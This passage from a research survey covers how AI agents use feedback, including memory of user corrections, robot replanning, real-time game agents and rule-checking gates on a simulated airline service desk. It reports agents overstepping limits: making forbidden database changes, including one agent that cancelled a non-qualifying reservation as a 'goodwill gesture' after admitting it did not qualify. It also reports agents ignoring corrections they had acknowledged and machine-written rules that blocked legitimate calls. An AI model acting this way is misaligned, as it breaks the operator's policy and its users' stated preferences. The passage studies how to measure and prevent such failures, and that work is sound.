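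In *TellOnce*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap for explicit corrections to coding agents. They collected 142 cases from about two months of one person's work in which the user had to correct an agent, for example for leaving debugging files behind. They turned 19 of these cases into new tasks with 29 preferences to check, and removed the preferences from the instructions. Six models then attempted the tasks with different kinds of help.

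| What the agent received | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
| No information about past corrections | 31.6% |
| Past corrections retrieved by Mem0, a memory system | 42.5% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task, as text | 54.0% |
| All the rules, as text | 55.0% |
| Relevant rules with explicit criteria, and checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Some agents repeated a rule in their plans and then broke it. Others treated the rule as less important than finishing the task. As in the map example, an agent could acknowledge a correction without carrying it out.

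### Turning a correction into a check

TellOnce, the system that Zhou and colleagues built, turns corrections into rules and, where possible, into automatic checks. The underlying model's weights don't change. Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "In this project, preserve comments explaining why a workaround is needed." The system handles this in four steps:

1. A language model decides whether the correction should last and where it applies. This one applies to all later work on the project. An instruction such as "be detailed this time" would not become a rule.
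2. The system compares the new rule with those it already has, and may revise or replace an old one.
3. It writes a check and tests it on examples of obeying the rule, breaking it, and cases where it doesn't apply. A separate call to the model labels the same examples without seeing the expected answers. If the labels disagree, the system rewrites the check, and if no version passes, it keeps the rule as advice only.
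4. In later tasks, the agent receives the relevant rules, and the system checks proposed actions, changed files and final replies. If the agent deletes the reason for a workaround but keeps the workaround, the check fails and the system asks for a revision.

To test whether corrections lasted, the researchers had three simulated users with fixed preferences correct the agents during learning tasks. They then froze what each system had learned and gave the agents new tasks without further corrections. One task set, ClawArena, involves questions and jobs based on files that change over time, and the other involves planning group trips. The table shows the percentage of questions on which the agent broke at least one of the user's preferences. PGMem is the best of the competing memory systems.

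| Tasks and model | No memory | PGMem | TellOnce rules as text | TellOnce rules and checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Luna | 99.8% | 73.6% | 49.8% | 34.7% |
| ClawArena, GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 81.5% | 55.5% | 39.2% |
| ClawArena, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.8% | 88.1% | 84.7% | 68.8% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.5% | 36.5% | 14.3% | 13.6% |
| Travel, GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
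| Travel, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

Agents can therefore keep following corrections, though far from perfectly. On the travel tasks, the checks added little to well-written rules. On ClawArena, they prevented violations in another 15 to 16% of questions, but for the two GPT models, stating the rules clearly accounted for most of the improvement. Task success stayed about the same.

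The benefit of the checks may be somewhat overstated because the same model, GPT-6 Luna, simulated the users, wrote the rules, ran the checks and scored the violations. The scorer wasn't shown which system had produced each answer, but a checker and a scorer built on the same model will tend to classify the same things as violations. Results also varied considerably between the three simulated users, and it is unclear how closely such users resemble people.

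Zhou and colleagues also tested corrections about work quality rather than personal preferences. After learning from 60 software tasks, the agents attempted 49 new ones. Before any new feedback, Luna's work had an average quality score of 38.2 with TellOnce and 36.4 without it, while Sol's had 38.6 and 37.0. After further conversation with the simulated user, TellOnce's advantage grew to 5.4 points for Sol but shrank to 0.6 for Luna. So lessons about how to do good work carried over to new tasks much less than preferences did.

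A system that remembers corrections also has to separate lasting ones from temporary ones. In a separate test with 192 instructions, TellOnce kept 113 of the 120 that should have lasted. It saved none of the 48 that applied only to the current task and held back all 24 whose scope was unclear. The researchers tested changes to existing rules mainly in small, controlled examples, so it is less clear how well the system would work for a user who keeps changing their mind.

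## Simulated worlds that report their state

Users usually send only a few messages during a task, but a game or a robot's sensors can report after every action. After each report, the agent has to work out whether its plan still holds, in many settings before the report goes out of date.

### Reports in a robot planner's prompt

Huang and colleagues compared three sets of reports in a simulated test of *Inner Monologue*, the early robot planner that took in feedback as text. A robot arm moved blocks and bowls around a table, following instructions such as putting each block in the bowl of the same color. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, chose the steps, and scripts supplied the reports. The researchers added random noise to the camera image and the arm's movements so that some actions would fail.

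The table covers six of the eight tasks and shows how often the robot completed each one in 50 attempts. The last row is the average for all eight.

| Task | List of objects only | Objects, and whether the last action worked | Objects, and which parts of the goal are done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up and place | 80% | 90% | 94% |
| Blocks in matching bowls | 56% | 70% | 82% |
| Blocks in mismatched bowls | 62% | 76% | 86% |
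| All blocks in one bowl | 52% | 46% | 56% |
| All blocks in one corner or on one side | 30% | 28% | 30% |
| Stack all the blocks | 4% | 10% | 26% |
| Average of eight tasks | 38% | 43% | 51% |

Reports on the last action helped a little, and reports on the whole goal helped more. This may be because, in the stacking task, the arm can knock over a tower it built earlier. A report that the last block reached its place won't reveal the damage, but a list of finished subgoals will. The version with whole-goal reports also worked more consistently when the planner reasoned step by step, so the reports may not account for all of the improvement.

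A report can also specify what an action lacked. In *LLAMA RIDER*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2023) gave Meta's Llama 2 this kind of feedback in the game Minecraft. If the agent tried to craft a stick with one plank, for example, it was told that a stick requires two. It could revise each failed choice up to five times. The agent completed 16 of 30 tasks at least once, but only one when the researchers removed both the feedback and a prompt that made the model compare its supplies with the requirements. Because they removed both together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

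### Replanning after a failed step

The later study *LERa* (Pchelintsev, Patratskiy and colleagues, 2025) tested robots that learn only that a step has failed and have to find the cause themselves. The researchers gave simulated household robots plans that would normally work, then changed the state of some objects, so a plan might include opening a microwave that was already open. In separate tabletop tasks, a robot arm sometimes dropped the block it was carrying.

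When a step failed, LERa sent the camera image to a model that can interpret pictures. The model described the scene and suggested a cause, explained how to fix the plan, and then wrote a new one. The table shows how often robots completed the task with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model. VirtualHome and ALFRED are household simulators, and about half of the episodes in each contained no changed objects.

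| Response to a failed step | VirtualHome | ALFRED, new rooms | Tabletop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue with the old plan | 50% | 32% | 19% |
| Explain and replan from the failure report, without an image | 50% | 43% | 75% |
| Replan from the image and the report in one step | 52% | 32% | 67% |
| Describe the image, explain, then replan | 94% | 54% | 67% |

In VirtualHome, the failure report was useless by itself because only the image showed what had gone wrong. The image was hardly more useful when the model had to replan immediately. On the tabletop, the robot could often recover without an image because a dropped block usually just needs to be picked up again.

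These experiments used an accurate failure checker, which a real robot wouldn't have, so Pchelintsev and colleagues also tested checkers that were sometimes wrong. Replanning still helped, but unreliable reports greatly reduced task completion. In familiar ALFRED rooms, robots that could replan completed 34% of tasks when the checker was wrong 5% of the time, and 22% when it was wrong 15% of the time. Without replanning, the figures were 25% and 13%.

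Errors this small can matter because the robot consults the checker after every step. If each verdict is wrong with probability e, the chance of completing n steps without a wrong verdict is (1 − e)ⁿ. For ten steps, that chance is 60% if e is 5% and 20% if e is 15%.

Looking at an object again can sometimes correct a detection error. In a trial with a physical robot arm, the object detector mistook a green pear for an apple, and the plan included picking up the apple. The robot failed to lift it, but the pear turned slightly, and LERa then recognized that it wasn't an apple and dropped that part of the plan.

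### What a paused simulation hides

The simulated worlds described so far change when the agent acts and pause while it reasons. A report therefore can't go out of date before the agent responds, and an agent that takes a minute to decide can score as well as one that takes a second.

In a world that keeps moving, a good decision can become a bad one before it takes effect. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, gives a definition. Let v(a, s) be 1 if action a is valid on screen s and 0 if it isn't. An action is stale when

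v(a, screen the agent saw) > v(a, screen when the action runs)

The action was valid when the agent chose it, but then a change on the screen made it invalid. For example, an agent might click where a button used to be.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ROAR*, measured how much better an agent seems to perform when a game pauses for its decisions. They built a shooting game in which players collect coins, avoid gun turrets and sometimes fight each other. The game can either wait for every player's decision or update at a fixed rate. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played with its extended reasoning switched off, but still typically needed 3.2 seconds per decision.

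| | Game waits | Update every 250 ms | Update every 40 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini's score, playing alone | 0.93 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gemini's score, in a team of four | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Share of Gemini's shots that hit | 82% | 61% | 23% |
| Simple rule-based program's score, playing alone | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

Gemini did far better than the rule-based program when the game waited. It did worse at both fixed rates because the program decides almost instantly.

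To check that delay was responsible, the researchers ran a faster model, Qwen 3.5 27B, on their own hardware and delayed its decisions. With updates every 250 milliseconds, its average score fell from 0.33 with no added delay to 0.18 with a one-second delay and 0.12 with three seconds. The share of updates at which it had an action ready fell from 74% to 8%. The delayed agent acted on older information and acted much less often, and this test doesn't show which lowered the score more.

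### The ordinary loop and the real-time loop

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, set out the difference between the two kinds of simulation as two loops. In the ordinary agent loop, the environment waits for the model to choose an action, however long that takes. In the real-time loop, the environment runs on its own schedule:

1. The environment reports its state, and the model starts to reason.
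2. After a fixed interval Δ, the harness checks whether the model has chosen an action.
3. If it has, the environment carries out the action. If it hasn't, the harness records that the agent did nothing.
4. The environment moves to its next state in either case, and the loop repeats.

If Δ is long enough for the model to always finish, the two loops give the same result. As Δ gets shorter, the time pressure rises.

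Δ is measured in tokens generated by the model instead of seconds, so the results don't depend on the computer's speed. Suppose a game updates every 200 tokens and the model needs 600 to decide. The game will change twice, with the agent doing nothing each time, before the model's action takes effect. Doing nothing can be a serious mistake if the agent is standing in traffic.

### One model to plan and another to act

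One remedy is to use two models, so that one can respond while the other is still thinking. Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) built such a system, AgileThinker, in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* and tested it on three games: Freeway, where the agent crosses lanes of traffic; Snake, where it collects food without hitting anything; and Overcooked, where it prepares soup with a scripted partner. If the agent hasn't chosen an action in time, it keeps moving in the same direction in Freeway and Snake, and stands still in Overcooked.

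The planning model, DeepSeek-R1, reasons without interruption about an earlier state of the game. Near the end of each update interval, the acting model, DeepSeek-V3, reads the latest state and whatever the planner has written so far, then chooses a move. The acting model's prompt warns that the planner's reasoning may be out of date and should serve as guidance rather than instruction.

In one game of Snake, the acting model playing alone went for the nearest food, trapped itself and crashed three moves later. The planner playing alone detected the trap, but it was working from a state two moves old. In AgileThinker, which combines the two, the acting model used the planner's warning and headed for safer food.

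The table shows average scores across the three games at medium difficulty, calculated from the paper's results. A score of 1 is the best that any agent achieved.

| Tokens per update | Acting model alone | Planning model alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| 16,000 | 0.39 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 8,000 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| 4,000 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.58 |

The planner performed very well when it had plenty of time but was nearly useless when it didn't. AgileThinker's performance dropped much less as time pressure rose. It also dropped less as the games got harder. At 8,000 tokens per update, AgileThinker's score fell from 0.88 on easy games to 0.50 on hard ones, while the acting model alone fell from 0.89 to 0.15.

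Wen and colleagues describe this advantage as consistent, but their detailed results include exceptions. In Snake at 4,000 tokens per update, the acting model alone scored 0.48 and AgileThinker scored 0.42. The researchers also tested a newer model, DeepSeek-V3.2, in both roles on hard games. At 4,000 tokens, it averaged 0.42 across the three games when it only acted and 0.39 in AgileThinker. An unfinished plan doesn't help much if the planner has had no time to find anything useful. AgileThinker also uses more computation than either model alone because it runs both at once.

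These tests are only loosely "real time". When the researchers repeated them with an actual clock, they set the games to update every six minutes, about the time DeepSeek took to generate 8,000 tokens. AgileThinker again did best in all three games. A faster model would allow shorter intervals, but the agent still gets thousands of tokens per move with this method.

AgileThinker also needs access to the planner's unfinished reasoning, which most commercial providers hide. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the acting model could read only finished plans. On medium-difficulty Freeway at 4,000 tokens per update, the combination of planner and acting model scored 0.26, compared with 0.12 for the acting model alone. At 16,000 tokens or more, the combination did no better than the planner alone.

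### Training a model while the game keeps moving

In AgileThinker, the researchers decide in advance how much of each interval the acting model gets. Schneider and colleagues wanted a single model to learn when to keep thinking and when to move. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by trial and error on Snake and on Frogger, a road-crossing game similar to Freeway. Their games updated every 50 to 400 tokens, far more often than in the tests of AgileThinker.

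The training differed from the usual method in three ways:

- **Real-time runs.** The game continued while the model reasoned, so the model could lose by taking too long.
- **New observations during reasoning.** Ordinarily, the harness reports a new state only after the agent acts, so a model that reasons through several updates is working from a stale state. Here the harness added each new state to the transcript as soon as it appeared, even in the middle of the reasoning.
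- **Gradually rising time pressure.** Training started at 1,600 tokens per update and shortened the interval in stages.

For the last of these, the researchers reduced the interval by the same proportion every 40 training steps, over 640 steps. The multiplier was

ρ = (Δ_end / Δ_start)^(40/640)

For a final interval of 50 tokens, ρ = (50/1,600)^(1/16) ≈ 0.81, so each change made the interval about a fifth shorter.

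Both games had three training tasks and one held-out task that the model never practiced. In Snake, the held-out task was to eat numbered pieces of food in the right order. The table shows the average reward in Snake, with 1 as a perfect result. Each row adds one change to the row above it.

| Training | Practiced tasks: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens | Held-out task: 200 tokens | 100 tokens | 50 tokens |
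|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with a game that waits | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| + real-time runs | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| + new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| + gradually rising pressure | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.60 |

Real-time runs helped at every speed. On the practiced tasks, they added 0.40 at 200 tokens per update and 0.53 at 50. The effects of the other two changes depended heavily on the speed. At 200 tokens, new observations added another 0.38 and gradual pressure added nothing. At 50 tokens, new observations added only 0.05, while gradual pressure added 0.25.

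New observations probably help most at the slower speed because the model has time to use them. With 200 tokens before the next update, it can compare the new state with its plan, change the plan and move. Fifty tokens are only a few dozen words, so by the time the model has taken in one change, another has arrived.

Another reason may be that an observation can interrupt the agent's reasoning only if the agent is still reasoning when it arrives. If the agent always moves before the next update, both reporting methods produce identical transcripts. A model trained at 50 tokens per update from the beginning has a strong incentive to answer almost immediately, so it may rarely see a new state while reasoning. Starting at 1,600 tokens gives it a chance to learn good reasoning before it has to be quick.

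Because the researchers added the changes in a fixed order, the table can't show what gradual pressure would achieve without the new observations. The benefit of gradual pressure at the highest speed also carried over poorly to the held-out task, where it raised the reward only from 0.57 to 0.60.

The researchers separated losses caused by wrong moves from losses caused by waiting too long in the held-out Frogger task, where the frog has to cross the road and return. At 50 tokens per update, the model with ordinary training lost every game by waiting too long. A comparison model, S1, was trained with a fixed limit on its reasoning before each move. It never ran out of time, but it lost 76% of its games through wrong moves and won the other 24%. The model with all three changes won 69%, lost 19% by waiting too long and lost 12% through wrong moves.

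In this study, AgileThinker earned only 18% of the available reward on average across the held-out tasks. But it ran on a 4-billion-parameter model with at most 400 tokens per update, so the result is weak evidence of how it performs with larger models and more time.

Training in a game that waits for the model can still improve its play in real time. Wang and colleagues trained a small model, Gemma 4 E4B, in the paused version of their shooting game. When it played alone, its score rose from 0.06 to 0.17 in that version and from zero to 0.14 when the game updated every 250 milliseconds. Gemma answered without extended reasoning, usually in less than a tenth of a second, so the pause had given it little opportunity to learn to respond slowly. Real-time training may matter mainly for models that reason at length.

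Schneider and colleagues' method has so far worked with one 4-billion-parameter model in two simple games. Unlike real sensors, these games report their state exactly and without delay. Counting only the tokens the model writes also leaves out the time the model takes to read each new report. Applying pressure gradually requires control over the speed of the world, which is possible in a simulator but not on a real road.

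### Delayed and noisy readings

Sensor readings can be out of date by the time the agent receives them. *IndoorR2X* (2026) tested this with simulated robots that divided up tasks using information from sensors around a building. When the readings arrived ten steps late, the success rate dropped to 87% and the robots traveled about 15% farther, because they had to change assignments that were based on outdated readings. The paper suggests timestamping each reading so that the planner can give old ones less weight or check them again.

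An old reading does no harm if the world has hardly changed since. In *Alpha* (2026), a simulated robot arm successfully picked up a block in all 15 trials with readings that were half a second old. The block had moved 2.5 centimeters in that time, but the gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5. In general, for an object moving at a steady speed, a delay should be harmless as long as

speed × delay < tolerance

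This condition does not account for what the robot does while it waits. *VLALagBench* (2026) tested models that turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, with a delay of 200 milliseconds. In one task, the target moved at 10 centimeters per second, so it traveled only 2 centimeters during the delay. One model succeeded 48.5% of the time when the robot stopped for each computation and 81.5% when it kept moving. Another model's success rate rose from 57% to 92%. Much of the harm from the delay therefore came from the pauses, not the age of the readings.

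More sensors can also make an agent slower. In *ROAR*, adding depth and sound to Gemini's image and text input raised its average score from 0.86 to 0.90 when the game waited for its decisions, but also raised its typical decision time from 3.0 to 3.8 seconds. When the game updated every 250 milliseconds, the score was 0.18 with or without the extra information.

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, found a case where random errors in the readings helped an agent, although the unreliable failure checkers had made agents worse. The agent had to open a lockbox, a mechanical puzzle in which some parts can move only when others are in the right position. In a simulated version, the researchers reversed the reported result of each action with a certain probability. GPT-4o solved the puzzle in 23% of trials with accurate reports and in about 66% when 40% of the reports were false.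 Its success rate fell again at higher error rates.

The false reports gave the agent less information, so they must have helped in some other way. If a part is equally likely to move or stay, an accurate report carries one bit of information, while a report that is wrong 40% of the time carries about 0.03 bits. Zenkri and Brock found a more likely explanation in the agent's repeated actions. With accurate reports, the agent repeated a sequence of three or more actions in about 80% of trials. These loops were about a quarter less common at the noise level where the agent did best.

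When an action has no effect, an accurate report shows the agent the same state as before, so the agent has little reason to try something different. Gumaan's clean retries led to repeated moves for a similar reason. A false report, by contrast, changes the transcript and may send the agent in a new direction.

The experiment used only 30 trials at each noise level, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so newer agents may not get stuck in the same way. With exact readings, a strategy modeled on how people solve such puzzles opened the box every time. The weakness was therefore in how GPT-4o used the reports, and the finding is no reason to make sensors less accurate.

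## Rule checks that stop a forbidden action before it runs

An agent with accurate, up-to-date readings can still do something its rules forbid. At the invented travel desk, only the rule checker prevented a forbidden refund. Several recent experiments test such checkers on τ²-bench, which includes an airline desk much like the invented one.

### A simulated airline desk

Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, built simulated service desks for an airline, a shop and a phone company. The airline desk has four parts:

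- **A simulated customer.** A language model plays the customer from private instructions, which may include pressing for something the airline doesn't allow.
- **Tools.** Six tools read a database of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six more change it.
- **A written policy.** The agent has this in its prompt. For example, a customer can cancel only within 24 hours of booking, if the airline has cancelled a flight, if the ticket is in business class, or if insurance covers the reason.
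- **A final check.** A program compares the database at the end with the correct one. Some tasks also check what the agent told the customer.

According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), a study of another rule checker, 24 of the 50 airline tasks require the agent to refuse. An agent that never changed anything would therefore pass the database check on nearly half of the tasks, so a success after a blocked action doesn't prove that the agent found a better plan.

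The simulated customers also make mistakes. When Barres and colleagues reviewed 100 airline conversations, they found customer errors in 47, and in 13 of these the error made the task impossible. Some of the original tasks also had wrong answers. *τ³-Bench*, a later release from Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, corrects many of them.

### Why a forbidden call looks like a success

The airline's cancellation tool checks only that the reservation exists, so a forbidden cancellation produces the same reply as a permitted one. The transcript then contains nothing that could lead the agent to change course, whereas an illegal move in Connect Four produces an error message.

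*Reason Less, Verify More*, published in July 2026, measured how often agents fail silently. In 78% of failed runs with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, the database ended up in the wrong state although no tool had reported an error. Some of these failures may have been other silent mistakes, such as booking the wrong flight, rather than forbidden actions.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) counted database changes in tasks where the agent should have changed nothing. Two GPT-4.1 models made such changes in 19.3% of airline runs and 0.8% of retail runs.

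Reading the transcript afterwards often doesn't reveal the problem either. Im had language models judge a set of runs that included 11 forbidden changes human reviewers had confirmed. GPT-4.1 mini approved 10 or all 11, depending on the setup, and the much stronger GPT-5.6 Sol approved six. When Sol also received the airline or shop policy, it caught all 11 but rejected 40 of the 55 entirely correct runs.

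Even the final database check can be disputed. *Soteria* (2026) describes a run in which GPT-5.4 mini upgraded a reservation to business class to make it eligible for cancellation, then cancelled it and received full credit. *Soteria* counts the upgrade as one of 29 violations in 50 airline tasks. But according to *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, the reference solution in a corrected version of this task includes the same upgrade. Counts of violations therefore depend on how researchers interpret the policy.

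### From a proposed cancellation to a refusal

*Reason Less, Verify More* uses the term "gate" for its simple rule checkers, which run just before any call that would change the database:

g(tool, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The gates always give the same verdict for the same call and database. The harness runs them in order and stops at the first rejection. If a gate crashes, the harness lets the call through, so a crash can't block a valid call but can let a forbidden one run.

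A run in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, which used a similar gate, shows the process:

1. The customer asks to cancel a reservation that meets none of the conditions for cancellation, and confirms the request when the agent asks.
2. The agent proposes a call to the cancellation tool with the reservation's number.
3. The gate compares the reservation's record with the cancellation rule and rejects the call.
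4. The harness leaves the database unchanged and returns an error that names the rule and the four conditions.
5. The agent gives up the cancellation and explains to the customer why none of the conditions applies.

The run passed both the database check and the check on what the agent told the customer.

### Success with and without the gates

*Reason Less, Verify More* tests four hand-written gates, which cover cancellations, baggage, passenger numbers and changes to records that the agent hadn't read. It runs the corrected airline tasks several times each, with and without the gates.

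| Model | Runs per condition | Success without gates | Success with gates | Gain in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% | 12.4 (4.0 to 21.2) |
| GPT-4o mini, new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% | 12.3 (4.1 to 21.3) |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% | 10.4 (0.4 to 20.8) |

The second row repeats the first with new random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. The gain hardly changed, so the first result wasn't due to a lucky set of runs. The interval didn't narrow even with three times as many runs, because the researchers calculated it by resampling tasks, and both experiments used the same 50. Adding tasks would make the estimate more precise, while running these ones more times would add little.

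The GPT-5.2 result is weaker evidence. Nobody repeated that test, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero.

The gates also made the smaller model more consistent. With them, it succeeded in all five runs on 13 of the 50 tasks (26%), up from four (8%) without them.

### Which tasks improved

If the gates caused the gain, it should appear mainly in tasks where they rejected something. For GPT-4o mini, they did so in 26 of the 50 tasks:

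| Tasks | Without gates | With gates | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 with at least one rejection | 13.8% | 33.1% | 19.2 |
| 24 with no rejections | 46.7% | 51.7% | 5.0 |

Weighting each gain by its number of tasks gives the overall result:

(26 × 19.2 + 24 × 5.0) / 50 ≈ 12.4

The first group contributes about 10 of these points. The second gain is not distinguishable from zero (95% interval −5.0 to 14.2). It probably reflects ordinary variation between runs, since a gate that never rejects anything cannot improve the result.

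The split doesn't show that every extra success followed a refusal. The gates rejected a call in 83 of the 250 runs, while the 26 tasks account for 130 runs, so the gates rejected no calls in at least 47 of those 130 runs.

GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern more strongly. Its success rate doubled from 33.3% to 66.7% on the 18 tasks where a gate rejected an action, and fell slightly on the other 32, from 76.9% to 74.4%.

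Choosing tasks in advance can make gates look much better. On eight tasks picked for their many violations, the gain was 30 points instead of 12.4. The rule checker from *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) raised success from 58% to 98%, according to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), but this result calls for similar caution because it comes from six selected airline and retail tasks.

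### Wrong refusals and agents that get stuck

A gate is only as good as its rule. The researchers measured each gate's precision, the share of its rejections that were correct:

precision = correct rejections / all rejections

They counted a rejection as correct if the task's reference solution also avoided the call. The table covers the four gates and a fifth that they tested but left out of the final set. The last column shows how overall success changed when they removed that row's gate from the set of five.

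| Gate | Rejections | Precision | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation rules | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Read a record before changing it | 90 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage allowance | 42 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy rules (left out) | 18 | 83% | +6 points |
| Fixed number of passengers | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The baggage gate was correct in only 2 of 42 cases. In the other 40, it blocked a change that the reference solution makes, so it mostly stopped the agent from making changes the task required.

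The researchers credit the cancellation gate with almost all of the 12-point gain, but removing it lowered success by only 2 points. The gate made the most rejections, all of them correct, but other gates may have blocked some of the same runs. The effects of removing a gate may also be largely chance, since success rose by 4 points without the passenger gate, which had made no wrong rejections.

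An agent may not choose a good next step after a gate correctly refuses its action. In task 39, GPT-4o mini kept attempting calls that the gates refused instead of finding a permitted plan, and all five runs failed. With GPT-5.2, success fell on three tasks in which gates rejected calls.

Im's experiments used a language model instead of fixed rules to review each proposed change, and this did not significantly reduce forbidden changes. In one retail run, the model also blocked a valid change. A customer wanted to modify a pending order, which the shop allows, but the model received only the first 800 characters of a tool result, and the order's status began at character 950. The model rejected the change five times, and the harness then ended the run with the order unmodified. A gate that reads the order's status from the database would avoid this mistake.

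### When the customer's claim is false

In task 48, a customer asks to cancel a booking and claims to have made it that morning, which would put it within the 24-hour limit. The database shows that the booking is 13 days old. In tests with GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1, agents with gates handled this task correctly in 16 of 16 attempts, compared with at most one in 16 for agents without gates. Because the gate checks only the booking date, the customer's claim did not affect the result.

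Newer models need less help with this task. SASY's *Tau2 Airline Benchmark*, a set of tests by the developers of a rule checker, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 handled it correctly in all five runs without enforcement. But the model failed every run of task 43, in which a customer with a basic economy ticket and a business-class ticket wants to cancel the basic economy one. Only the business-class ticket qualifies for cancellation.

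The agent passed task 43 five times out of five with carefully written rules. When a language model translated the policy into rules, nine of ten versions wrongly allowed the cancellation because the database showed that the customer had a business-class reservation. They didn't check that it was the reservation the agent was about to cancel.

SASY's test covers only five tasks, all of which call for a refusal. Opus passed 17 of 25 runs without enforcement and all 25 with the handwritten rules.

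### Tools that enforce their own rules

Unlike the airline's cancellation tool in τ²-bench, the retail desk's tool checks that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid. If either check fails, it returns an error and changes nothing, so a gate that checks the same rule is redundant. Success on eight retail tasks fell from 62.5% without gates to 57.8% with them. The drop could be due to chance, but much of it comes from a programming mistake that made the gates block corrected requests the tools would have accepted.

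In another test on BFCL, a benchmark for tool calls, a gate rejected nothing in 200 tasks, and the success rate stayed about the same. Bad calls in BFCL usually return an error even without a gate.

From these results, *Reason Less, Verify More* sets out five conditions that a benchmark must meet to test gates of this kind:

1. Agents act through structured tool calls, so that a program can read the proposed action.
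2. The tools carry out forbidden actions without an error.
3. A program can decide whether an action breaks a rule from the call and the current state alone.
4. The grader checks the final state.
5. The tasks actually lead agents to break the rules.

The researchers found no second benchmark that met all five conditions. The closest was WorkBench, a simulated office, but its tasks rarely lead agents to break rules, and only one of five gates rejected any calls there. The third condition also excludes many real policies, because a program can compare dates but can't decide whether a customer's hardship justifies an exception.

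But retail tools don't enforce every rule. Yu and colleagues found that 30.8% of the state-changing calls by an agent with 26 billion parameters broke at least one retail rule, compared with 66.3% for the airline. These figures are much higher than Im's partly because they cover more kinds of rules, including the requirement that the customer confirm a change first. Under a looser reading of the confirmation rule, the airline figure falls to 36.8%. A tool with access only to the order can't check whether the customer agreed, so a gate that also tracks the conversation can still be useful in retail.

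### What the first experiment could not separate

*Reason Less, Verify More* developed and tested its gates on the same 50 tasks, and the repeat used new seeds but no new tasks. The gates may therefore work better on these tasks than on others. The cancellation gate's perfect precision suggests that its rule is sound, but a proper test would apply the finished gates to new tasks.

The experiment also didn't separate the effect of blocking an action from that of the message explaining why. It didn't test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. Such a prompt seems unlikely to help in task 48, where the agent is wrong about the booking date, not the rule, but it might prevent violations that involve no deception.

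### Later tests with other models

*How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, published in September 2026, tested gates on the same airline desk with different models and rules. The agent's own model turned the policy into 16 rules, which the researchers refined after comparing them with reference solutions. They then tested different ways of giving the rules to Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, with 100 runs for each. The prompt always included the policy.

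| How the rules reached the agent | Success | Forbidden changes made |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt only | 39% | 26 |
| Summary of what the rules allow, shown with each record | 52% | 4 |
| Warning that the agent could override by repeating the call | 49% | 8 |
| Refusal | 54% | 0 |

The success rates in the three lower rows are too close to rank. Giving the agent relevant facts at the right moment helped about as much as refusing the action, but only refusal prevented every forbidden change. Agents usually overrode the warning under pressure from the customer. In one run, the agent acknowledged that the reservation didn't qualify for cancellation, then cancelled it as a goodwill gesture because a colleague had supposedly promised this to the customer.

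The gate made no clear difference to the smaller Qwen3.6-35B, which succeeded in 73.0% of runs without it and 75.5% with it. That model rarely attempted anything the rules forbade. Its mistakes were mostly wrong details in permitted changes, such as the wrong flight or payment method, and the rules don't cover those details.

The next table combines these results with the earlier ones. For the Qwen models, the first column of figures shows how often the rules would have rejected a call in runs without a gate. For the OpenAI models, it shows how often the gates did reject one, including wrong rejections.

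| Model | Runs with a rejected call | Gain from the gates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 33% | 12.4 points |
| Qwen3-235B | 24% | 15 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 17% | 10.4 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 3.5% | 2.5 points, possibly chance |

A rule check can turn a failed run into a success only if the agent attempts a forbidden action, so apart from random variation, the gain in success rate can't exceed the share of runs in which that happens. Larger models don't necessarily attempt forbidden actions less often. Qwen3.5-9B, the smallest Qwen model tested, attempted them in 3% of runs, compared with 24% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

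Yu and colleagues generated gates automatically and tested them in October 2026. The gates cut the share of state-changing calls that broke a rule from 66.3% to 2.6% in airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail tasks. In the airline tasks, the agents also made far fewer state-changing calls overall, 116 instead of 353. Task success did not fall, and in the airline tasks the agents more often succeeded several times in a row.

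Rules written by a language model need careful checking before use. In one of Yu and colleagues' early versions, "authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that perform the authentication, so no agent could have recovered by replanning. Another rule looked sound but refused 95.9% of the calls it applied to in runs that had succeeded without it. Yu and colleagues found this by replaying the rules over recordings of earlier runs, which requires no new conversations.

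## What an explanation adds to a refusal

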